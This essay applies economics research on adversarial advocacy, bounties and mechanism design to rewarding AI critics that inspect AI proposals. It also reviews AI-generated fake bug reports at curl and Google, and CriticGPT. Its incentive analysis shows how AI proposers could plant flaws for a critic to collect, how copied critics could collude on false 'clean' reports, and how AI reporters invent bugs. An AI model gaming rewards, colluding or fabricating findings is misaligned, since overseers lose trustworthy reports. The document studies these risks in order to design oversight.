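Competitors may also profit from leaving a weak patent unchallenged. *How Strong Are Weak Patents?* (Farrell and Shapiro, 2005) analyses a patent owner that licenses a technology to competing firms. If the technology saves $10 per item, the owner and the firms will often agree on a royalty of the full $10, even if the patent would probably fail in court. The owner pays the firms a lump sum to compensate for the patent's weakness. The firms keep this money, while their customers pay prices that reflect the full royalty. Customers would do better if a court tested the patent first.

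The hospital's proposers could reach a similar truce that harms the hospital, although because there are only two of them, the one that exposes its rival doesn't have to share the benefit. A firm that challenges a patent can usually drop its case in return for a payment. Management could make this kind of settlement harder by refusing to let a proposer withdraw an accusation.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

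Competitors were not among the main groups that uncovered fraud in the best-known study of the question, even though a company has plenty to gain when a rival is caught cheating. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played important parts in uncovering them, while investors, auditors and the US financial markets regulator contributed less than their official roles would suggest.

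Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by access to information. Employees see the accounts and the factory floor, while competitors see the finished product and the published results. Employees also came forward more readily where they could claim a share of what the government recovered. Competitors may also have feared that a scandal would hurt the whole industry, as honest Chinese dairy producers might have in 2008.

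The study covers only frauds that somebody eventually exposed, so competitors might do better or worse with the rest. Its main lesson for the hospital is probably that access matters. A rival that can read plan B but not B's working notes or test results is in much the same position as an outside company. If management also gave an inspecting system those records, its view would be closer to an employee's.

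### Competing to show bad news

Laboratory experiments can show what difference a competitor makes, because the experimenter knows what each person is hiding. In *Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019), 173 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Nottingham, played 30 rounds of a game. A sender received a private number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or hide it, but could not lie about it. The receiver then reported the number, or guessed it if the sender had hidden it. Receivers earned more for accurate answers, and senders earned more when the receiver's answer was higher.

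Some receivers faced one sender. Others faced two and picked the one they preferred, and that sender then had a 75% chance of being the one who earned money from the round. The table shows how often senders revealed each number.

| Sender's number | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

According to the theory of unravelling, only senders with a 1 should stay silent. Competition moved people towards this prediction, reducing the overall share of hidden numbers from 42% to 35%. But competing senders still hid most of their 2s. A judge that relied on competition alone would therefore learn a good deal about mediocre plans but much less about bad ones.

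Receivers earned more with two senders because they saw more of the numbers, not because they got better at guessing the hidden ones. Their guesses about hidden numbers did not differ significantly between one sender and two, although hidden numbers averaged 1.9 with one sender and 1.6 with two. They guessed too high partly because they underestimated how often senders revealed middling and high numbers. Sheth contrasts this with an auction experiment by Penczynski and Zhang (2017), where competition also made sellers reveal more, but buyers did not adjust their bids enough for what sellers left out and were no better off.

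Judges may learn with practice to distrust silence. In a 1989 auction experiment that Sheth describes, buyers gradually came to assume the worst about anything a seller concealed. Sheth's participants received no feedback between rounds, so they had little chance to learn this. The hospital could give an AI judge that chance by training it on thousands of plans and telling it afterwards what each silent author had known.

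The senders in Sheth's experiment revealed facts about themselves, so the results are evidence about how candid a plan's author will be, not whether rivals expose each other. The senders also had perfect knowledge of their numbers and proof of them, while an AI proposer may have neither.

### Opposing advocates or a judge who asks questions

In an adversarial trial, each side collects evidence and argues for itself. In an inquisitorial one, the judge leads the questioning or appoints a neutral expert. Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues compared the two in laboratory experiments published in 2000. When only one party knew the damaging facts, the inquisitorial procedure brought out more of them. The adversarial procedure did better when the other party had a clue about them.

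If a proposer has deliberately put a flaw in its plan and its rival has no idea where to look, management may learn more by questioning the proposer than by asking the rival to argue against the plan. But if the rival has seen something odd in a test, an adversarial hearing gives it a reason to investigate.

A clue is of limited use if the advocates can say what they like. Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins tested this in *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), where people solved problems with advice from two competing experts. Competition alone didn't bring less sophisticated participants up to the level of the others, but it did when the experts also faced a penalty for lying or a threat of verification. Having the experts exchange reasons for their answers helped in a similar way. However, none of this made people as accurate on hard problems as on easy ones, and choosing a hospital's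 records system is a hard problem.

Advocates can also mislead a judge without hiding evidence. *Adversarial decision-making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that has all the evidence but must choose between two interpretations of it, one from each side. If the court can always tell which interpretation fits the evidence better, both sides offer the one that fits best, because the opponent could beat any exaggeration. If the court sometimes makes mistakes, both sides exaggerate.

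Suppose management has tried plan A in one ward, and both proposers have the results. The estimate that best fits them is that a hospital-wide switch would disrupt work for 10 days. A's proposer says 10 days, while B's proposer says 30, which fits the results only a third as well. The table shows what happens in the model as the judge gets better at comparing the two estimates.

| Judge | Chance that it accepts 30 days | Average finding |
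|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 20 days |
| Compares them roughly | 25% | 15 days |
| Compares them more carefully | 10% | 12 days |
| Never makes a mistake | 0% | 10 days |

A's proposer would respond by claiming fewer than 10 days, but the two exaggerations don't necessarily cancel out. A's proposer can't claim less than zero, for example, while B's proposer has much more room above 10. Froeb and colleagues find that the errors favour the side with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. The bias shrinks as the judge gets better at comparing interpretations or has more evidence. Management could extend the trial to more wards, or pay a neutral analyst to interpret the results.

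### Cheap searches and missing reputations

The biggest practical difference between these human rivals and AI proposers may be how much it costs to look for flaws. A patent challenge requires lawyers and technical experts, whereas an AI system might search a rival's plan overnight for a few dollars. In the patent example, a competitor would mount a challenge if it cost 0.1 instead of 8, even if it had to share the benefit with nine others.

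If searching for flaws cost little, proposers would also make many weak accusations. In the hospital's contest, a confirmed flaw raises a proposer's chance of adoption from 1/2 to 1. If an accusation cost only a thousandth of the prize, and a failed one left the plans tied, the proposer would gain from making any accusation with more than a 1 in 500 chance of success. The technicians might then have to check hundreds of accusations to confirm one flaw. Management could require a deposit worth a twentieth of the prize and keep it whenever the technicians don't confirm the flaw. The proposer would then make only accusations with at least a 9% chance of success, but would also withhold some warnings about serious flaws that were unlikely to be confirmed. Management could instead pay outsiders for each flaw they prove, as software companies do with bug bounties.

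Human rivals also have reputations that outlast a single dispute. A contractor that protests every award may worry about annoying a customer it hopes to work for again, and its lawyers have to appear before GAO in other cases. An AI proposer with no memory of past contests has neither concern, so it may be more willing than a contractor to report real flaws and to invent false ones.

Human competitors often differ in experience, suppliers and staff, which helps them notice different things. AI proposers may share blind spots, however little effort searching takes them, but the choices they make in their own plans can still direct their attention. ATP had built its whole bid around the certification rule and had offered a less capable terminal because of it, so it had good reason to check whether iGov had met the rule too. Similarly, a proposer that has given something up to include an extra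 safeguard is likely to notice when its rival has left it out, but if both have left it out, neither has that reason to look.

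## Would paying critics for verified flaws work better than paying them to win?

Management could pay a critic of plan A 100 if the plan loses, for whatever reason. Or it could pay the critic 100 for each flaw that the technicians confirm and charge 25 for each claim that fails. The second scheme resembles software companies' bug bounties, except that those rarely charge for a bad report.

Suppose the critic has no plan of its own, and management picks at random between the two plans unless the technicians confirm a flaw in one of them. A critic paid to win earns 50 on average if it says nothing. The table shows how much it gains or loses on average by making a claim.

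| Chance that the technicians confirm the claim | Critic paid to win | Critic paid per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +1 | −22.5 |
| 10% | +5 | −12.5 |
| 20% | +10 | 0 |
| 50% | +25 | +37.5 |
| 90% | +45 | +87.5 |

A critic paid to win gains from making any claim that might succeed, even a weak one. Paying it for each verified flaw instead leads it to withhold weak claims and gives it more reason to report strong ones.

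### When a critic should report

Let *R* be the payment for a confirmed flaw, *F* the charge for a failed claim and *p* the chance of confirmation. Reporting earns the critic *pR* − (1 − *p*)*F* on average, so the critic reports when *p* is greater than *F*/(*R* + *F*), which is 0.2 when *R* = 100 and *F* = 25.

The right threshold depends on how much a check costs and how much a confirmed flaw saves. If management is about to adopt plan A, which is flawed, a confirmed report lets it adopt plan B instead and get +4 rather than −10, a saving of 14. If a check costs the hospital 0.7, management should want to hear any claim with more than a 5% chance of being right, so *F* should be about 5 rather than 25. A threshold of 0.2 makes sense only if a check costs 2.8. The simplest way to set the right threshold is to charge the critic the cost of the check when a claim fails and pay it the saving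 minus that cost when a claim succeeds.

The rule also gives a critic with no plan of its own a reason to look for flaws. If the critic has a 24% chance of finding a flaw in plan A that the technicians will confirm, searching earns it 24 on average. With a fixed fee, it would earn the same whether it searched or not.

This critic earns as much for a flaw that both plans share as for any other. A rival proposer offered the same bounty on top of a prize of 100 would risk its own chance of the prize by reporting a shared flaw, so it needs to be more than 33% confident. For a flaw in plan A alone, B's proposer needs only 14%, because a confirmed report also wins it the contract. It would therefore report a flaw in its rival's plan on weaker evidence than a flaw in both plans.

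The earlier advice to penalise only claims that the technicians prove false applies here too. A critic might be almost sure that plan A has a flaw, but expect an 18% chance of confirmation, a 5% chance of disproof and a 77% chance of no result. Penalising every unconfirmed claim would keep it silent. If the penalty applies only to disproved claims, reporting the flaw has an expected value of 18 − 1.25 = 16.75.

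### Why anyone would pay by outcome

Management can pay for a flaw only if it can recognise one. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), the best-known argument for paying by outcome, instead assumes that an organisation can't tie pay to evidence. The organisation wants investigators to look for arguments on both sides of a decision but can't see how hard they work, so it has to base their pay on the decision it makes.

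The hospital can illustrate their argument. Suppose there may be evidence for plan A and evidence for plan B. Searching for either takes effort worth 10 and succeeds 30% of the time. If management receives only one piece of evidence, it adopts the plan that evidence favours. If it receives both or neither, it keeps the old system.

Suppose a neutral investigator is paid whenever management adopts a plan, and each search has a 30% chance of finding evidence for a different plan. The chance of payment is 30% after one search and 42% after two. The second search adds only 12 percentage points because if both succeed, the findings cancel out and the investigator isn't paid. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would add nothing, and no payment of this kind would get the investigator to do both. Two opposed advocates don't have this problem, because neither wants the evidence that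 would help the other side.

| Arrangement | Smallest payment that gets both searches done | Average total pay |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral investigator, paid if management adopts a plan | 83 | 35 |
| Two advocates, each paid if management adopts its plan | 48 | 20 |
| One neutral investigator, paid for each confirmed piece of evidence | 33 | 20 |

The last row goes beyond Dewatripont and Tirole's argument to show how much it depends on the hospital being unable to pay for evidence. When the technicians can confirm what an investigator finds, a neutral investigator costs no more than two advocates and has no reason to hide anything. Advocates may have other advantages, though. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that depend on both the decision and the information provided, and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

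Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that the decision maker in *Advocates* can commit in advance to payments based on outcomes, while the decision maker in their own model cannot. An AI developer can commit fairly easily by fixing the reward before training starts.

Paying by outcome is therefore most attractive for flaws like the tired nurses, which nobody can check before the weekend. But these are also the easiest flaws for a critic to invent. Advocates in the example search hard because only real evidence changes the decision. If a confident remark can also change it, they don't need to search as hard.

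### How critics could exploit a bounty

If every confirmed flaw pays 100, a critic will earn more by finding fifty misspelled labels in plan A than by spending the same time finding one dangerous interaction between two programs. Management should therefore pay more for flaws that would do more harm. If there is also a fixed charge *F* for failed claims, critics will need more confidence to report minor flaws than serious ones. With *F* = 25, a critic needs 71% confidence to report a flaw worth 10, but only 5% for one worth 500. The drawback is that somebody has to judge how serious each flaw is, and the critic will argue that every flaw is serious.

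A proposer might also put a flaw in its own plan and tell the critic where to find it. If exposure loses the proposer a 1/2 chance at a prize of 100 and the critic earns 100, the pair gains 50 on average. Management could remove the gain by making the proposer pay the bounty. But proposers would also pay for honest mistakes, so they might submit less ambitious plans. AI systems can't easily share a reward with each other, but they may not need to if a developer trains one model to do both jobs. Both rewards would then shape the same model, and it could learn to plant flaws that it later finds.

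Checks take time even when critics are honest. At a threshold of 0.2, the technicians might check five claims for each flaw they confirm. Management could require the critic to supply a test that reproduces the flaw, which moves much of the work to the critic but may exclude flaws that are hard to demonstrate. In training, the developer could instead check one claim in five, chosen at random, and multiply both *R* and *F* by five. The critic's average reward per claim would stay the same, so the threshold would too. Random checks work much less well when management is choosing a real plan, because management needs to know whether the other four claims are true.

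Several critics may report the same flaw. Paying each of them in full is expensive, and paying only the first encourages hasty reports. Splitting the payment rewards critics for looking where others don't, but it makes them more cautious about reporting obvious flaws. A critic that expects to share 100 with nine others needs to be as confident before reporting as it would for a flaw worth 10 to it alone. Management could reduce the charge for claims that several critics make independently, but critics running on similar models might then make the same mistake and be charged little for it.

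The hardest problem is that critics will neglect flaws the technicians can't confirm. A critic with time for one search will look for a checkable flaw that would cost the hospital 10 before an uncheckable one that would cost it 50. Management could settle the claim about the nurses after the switchover weekend, but only if it adopts plan A despite the warning. If a critic expects that to happen half the time, its expected *R* and *F* are both halved. The threshold is still 0.2, but the critic has only half as much incentive to investigate. A flaw spread over many steps poses a similar problem, because there may be no single claim for the technicians to confirm.

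A per-flaw reward also gives critics little reason to inspect plans that are probably sound. Suppose the reward is 100 per flaw, one plan in a hundred has a flaw, and a critic finds 80% of flaws. The critic then earns an average of 0.8 per plan it searches. Planting flaws in one plan in five would add about 16 to that average, but management would have to make the planted flaws convincing and remember to remove them.

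### What AI did to bug bounties

Bug bounties are the largest experiment in paying for verified flaws. The open-source project curl, whose data-transfer software runs on billions of devices, started one in 2019. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of over $1,100 each. For years, more than 15% of the reports it received described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people submitted long, plausible reports that AI systems had largely made up.

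The reporting rule explains why, since reporters paid almost nothing for a failed claim and only the effort of writing it deterred them. Once an AI system could write a report for about a dollar, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a typical reward made one worth sending. Each report took time from three or four volunteers.

The Linux news site LWN describes how Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, tried to discourage these reports. When he added a question about AI use to the submission form, people admitted to it for three or four reports and then stopped. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. Reporters also labeled every finding critical. The project ended the bounty in January 2026, and curl's disclosure policy now says it never offers rewards. The maintainers had considered charging people to submit reports but thought this would keep out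 some who had found real problems.

According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, the invented reports had practically stopped by April. Reports arrived at about double the 2025 rate, but 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, and many more than before described ordinary bugs. Almost all the reporters were using AI.

It is unclear whether removing the money fixed the problem, because AI models also improved a great deal over the same months, and maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Still, curl's experience shows that critics can supply plenty of good reports without a cash reward, at least when the software is famous and a discovery brings credit.

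Google's experience suggests that better models have not solved the problem in programmes that still pay rewards. Its bounty for open-source software paid from $100 to $31,337, depending on the severity of the flaw and the importance of the project. In March 2026 the company warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, including invented and low-impact bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). It also began to demand stronger proof, such as a test that reproduced the bug (CSO Online, 2026, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*). That evidently wasn't enough, because in October Google stopped accepting most reports to the programme until 2027 and said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google's programme and curl's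 cover different software, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

Real flaws can also overwhelm the people who have to deal with them. By mid-2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, most of them careful, and its maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so they could rest. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that has awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking new submissions because flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed, according to Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*. Hospital management may have an easier time because it can reject a plan with too many flaws, whereas curl's maintainers have to repair software that people already use.

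As finding flaws gets cheaper, a judge can also pay less for each one. SecurityWeek reports that Google has cut some rewards for bugs in its Chrome browser to a tenth of what they were, while still offering up to $250,000 for a complete attack. Google expected its total payouts to exceed 2025's record of $17.1 million. If the hospital cut its rewards too, it should lower the charge for failed claims in proportion, to keep the threshold the same.

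The hospital has a big advantage over curl and Google because it controls its critics. An AI critic can't open a new account to escape a charge, and the developer can subtract *F* directly from its reward in training. A critic that overestimates its own accuracy would lose reward until it learned to be more careful.

### Critics trained on planted bugs

CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in the 2024 paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, is probably the best-documented attempt to train an AI critic on known flaws. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to explain each one. The contractors tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least one time in three. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI rewarded CriticGPT during training for the kind of critique the contractors preferred.

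CriticGPT's reward therefore came from human ratings, not directly from confirmed flaws, but the raters knew about at least one real bug in most of the code. That seems to have been important, since critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on the researchers' automated tests. Raters also agreed with each other less when they had no known bug to refer to, which probably made the reward less reliable.

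In the CriticGPT experiments, critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also invented more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing among them with a larger or smaller bonus for each extra claim. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ordinary ChatGPT, but many more than human reviewers. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer.

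OpenAI didn't know the best balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms. The reporting rule gives one, at least when the judge checks claims one at a time. A critic should include a claim if its chance of being right exceeds the cost of a check divided by the saving from a confirmed flaw. By that rule, a hospital that would lose 50 from a flawed plan should accept far more false alarms than a programmer looking for minor bugs.

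In one test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique found such a problem 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from the critique influencing the reviewer, but as a rough success rate, 24% is just enough to justify reporting at *R* = 100 and *F* = 25.

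More recent systems do better on some tasks. GPT-5.4 had a success rate of more than 80% when Madvil and colleagues had it read agents' records piece by piece. The rate can still be low for serious flaws in well-tested work. In May 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to analyse curl's code. The analysis described about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false alarms, but it also listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one of the five, classed another as an ordinary bug and dismissed three. A critic's own statement that it has confirmed a flaw should therefore not trigger the payment.

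Critics rewarded for winning have a more mixed record. Kenton and colleagues' critic was useful only once they limited the length of its critiques. The studies used different tasks and models, so their results don't show which reward is better. Ebadian and colleagues' pairs of research proposals would allow a fair test. An experimenter could train two copies of a model to criticise the proposals, one under each reward, and compare the real flaws each reported with the ones it invented.

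### Scoring critics on each other's reports

Both rewards require a way to judge a claim, either the technicians' verdict or management's decision. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) examines ways to get honest behaviour from AI agents when the designer knows neither what they want nor what they can do. Two of its methods use one agent to discipline another, and both rely on the fact that a reward to an AI system is only a number, so it can be increased without spending more money.

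In the first method, agents report what they know at the same time, and each earns a score based on how well its report predicts the other's. The paper's numerical example can easily be applied to the hospital. Suppose plan A is equally likely to be flawed or sound, and two critics each run a test on it. If the plan is sound, both tests come out clean. If it is flawed, exactly one test reveals a problem, and it is equally likely to be either critic's. Both critics want management to adopt the plan even if it is flawed.

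A critic that sees a problem knows that the other test was clean. A critic with a clean test thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other was clean too. The scores reward each report for the prediction it implies:

| Critic's report | Score if the other reports a clean test | Score if the other reports a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Problem | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the other critic is honest. A critic that saw a problem then scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. A critic with a clean test averages 5/9 by reporting that and 1/3 by inventing a problem. Honesty scores 2/9 more in both cases, and the technicians never have to check anything. A second part of the reward cancels whatever the critics would gain from having the plan adopted.

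This result is surprising for accusations that nobody can check, but it depends on demanding assumptions. The designer must know what each kind of critic believes about the others, and critics with different information must hold different beliefs. A proposer that hid a flaw and one that overlooked it might expect the same report from a rival, in which case no score of this kind could tell them apart. If the beliefs differ only slightly, the rewards must be large. If lying were worth 1 to a critic for some other reason, management would have to multiply the scores in the table by at least 4.5. If a critic with a clean test were 95% sure that the other's test was clean, instead of 67%, management would have to multiply the resulting scores by 200.

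Each critic must also expect the other to be honest. Bergemann and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, but it isn't the only one in this example. If one critic always reports a problem and the other always reports a clean test, neither gains by changing its report, and management learns nothing. Two critics that colluded by always reporting clean tests would each score 7/9, or about 0.78, while honest critics would average 0.67. Each could gain by breaking this agreement in a single contest, but copies of one model might both keep to it.

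A method of this kind has some experimental support in language models. Bergemann and colleagues describe experiments by Qiu and others, who used an additional model to estimate how one system's answer should predict another's. Training on the resulting scores recovered most of the accuracy that models had lost when the researchers trained them to deceive.

The second method makes each agent's reward depend on how far its answer is from the other's. Bergemann and colleagues use the remaining disagreement to work out how biased each agent is, then adjust the rewards to cancel the biases. Penalising disagreement alone would not be enough, because the agents could agree on the same wrong answer.

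Suppose two critics know that the weekend switch would disrupt work for 10 days. One would like management to believe 6 days and the other 14. Management knows that these biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are. It can design rewards under which the critics settle on estimates that differ by only a tenth of the gap between their biases, so they report 9.6 and 10.4 days. From the 0.8-day difference, management can infer that the biases are 8 days apart, and therefore −4 and +4. The rewards offset these biases automatically as the critics choose their estimates, and management can make the remaining error as small as it likes.

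The method needs agents that know the truth, so it corrects bias but not ignorance. It also needs a known relationship between the biases. Suppose management believes they are equal and opposite, but one critic exaggerates by 2 days and the other by 10. Their biases are still 8 days apart, so management would apply the same correction. The critics would then report 15.6 and 16.4 days, agreeing almost as closely as they should, but both would be wrong by about 6 days. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not follow any known curve and leave open how to design the rewards in that case.

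Management could guard against this by occasionally mixing in questions that the technicians can answer, such as how long the switch took in a ward that has already tried it. If both critics overestimated those figures too, management would know that their agreement about the weekend was weak evidence.
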